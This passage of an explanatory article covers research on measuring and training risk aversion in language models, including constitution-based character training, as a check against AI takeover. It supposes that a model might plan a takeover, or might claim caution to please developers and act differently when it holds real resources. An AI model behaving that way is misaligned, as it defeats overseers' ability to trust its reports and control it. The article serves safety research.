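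It isn't obvious what the successful models learned. In one benchmark question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between a gamble with a 14% chance of losing it all and one with a 22% chance but a much larger potential gain. The CARA agent takes the first. A model could get this right by calculating utilities or by picking the option less likely to lose everything. The second method would work equally well if the prize were a galaxy, so success at huge stakes need not mean that the model has acquired a utility function with a ceiling. That method would also make the model too cautious when a gamble is clearly worthwhile, so the benchmark includes separate questions to detect this.

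Researchers disagree about which method works best. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that direct preference optimisation consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result. They also found that changing the prompt mostly did not shift a model's attitude in new situations. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) reports reliable control through activation steering, although this was the weakest method on Qwen3-8B. The studies used different models and tasks, so it is too early to say which method is best.

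#### Teaching a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. They put the constitution in one copy of a model's prompt and trained a second copy to answer as the first would, without seeing the constitution. The training used 960 open-ended situations and no menus of numerical gambles, so the model couldn't simply learn the format of the test.

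The training experiments used two Qwen and two Gemma models, with twelve versions of the constitution for each. All four models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but training instilled it much more fully in the Gemma models. The amount of training mattered most. Statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the models choose Cooperate less often.

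On the standard test, this approach did about as well as training on the gambles themselves. The results differed when the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or replacing numbers with words like "likely". On the Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time across four such changes, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original gambles. That comparison uses the best of twelve versions, so it somewhat overstates the method's advantage. On Gemma, the ordinary methods did as well or better.

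When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on gambles often repeated the answer format they had learned and put everything into the risky option. By contrast, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a good bet. Models with either problem could appear risk-averse on the standard test, but they had not reliably learned the intended degree of caution.

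#### A side effect on patience

The character training also made all four models more likely to say that they preferred a smaller reward soon to a larger one later, though nobody had aimed for this. Their stated interest in power changed only slightly, and their interest in wealth stayed about the same.

An AI that prefers immediate rewards has less reason to spend years preparing for a takeover, and might be content with prompt payment. But the same preference makes an AI that does plan a takeover act sooner, and it lowers the value of promised future wages. The evidence that language models have this preference comes from questionnaires, so it isn't clear whether they would be impatient in practice.

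All four models also came to agree somewhat less with evidential decision theory. Wilkinson argued that this theory can lead a cautious agent towards risk neutrality, so the shift might make trained caution more durable.

### What gamble questions can show about power

Asking a model to choose between gambles can show whether it chooses by expected value, whether it treats its own resources differently from a person's, and whether training changes its choices. The answers are much weaker evidence about whether it would attempt a takeover.

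The main tests use even odds, but a takeover attempt might have a 30% or a 2% chance of success. People often give small chances more weight than they deserve, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets. A model that had learned to do the same could appear risk-neutral at 50% and still favor long shots. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves call for tests with very small chances of extreme results.

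Small gambles also can't reveal slight curvature in utility that would matter greatly for a large prize. A CARA agent with an α of 0.02 per token would prefer the 20-token gamble to a sure 9 tokens and a sure 10 to the gamble, just as GPT-5.6 does. With the same α per unit in the worked case, that agent would choose Gradual. A risk-neutral agent could give the same answers about the small gambles but would choose Decisive.

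The tests also don't separate an agent's attitude to risk from how much use it has for the prize. A model might choose a guaranteed 8 GPU cores over a gamble because it dislikes gambling, or because 8 are enough for its work. A model that dislikes gambling would probably be cautious about money and influence too, while one that simply has enough cores might gamble freely on anything it needed more of. Apparent risk neutrality is also ambiguous, because a model with no use for tokens may treat the question as arithmetic and give the textbook answer.

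The choices are also hypothetical, and a capable model may realise that it won't receive any GPU cores. It could describe itself as cautious because developers reward cautious answers, then act differently when it controls real resources. Its written explanations do not rule this out, since they may not match what produced its choice.

A model that loses a gamble over tokens loses only the tokens, whereas a failed takeover would probably end its chances for good. A business simulation could include that danger by letting a model either reinvest modest profits or stake the whole company on one deal, with bankruptcy ending the run. Its choices would reveal more about how it chooses between gradual and decisive strategies than any single coin flip would, if it cared about the company's survival and didn't treat the exercise as a game.
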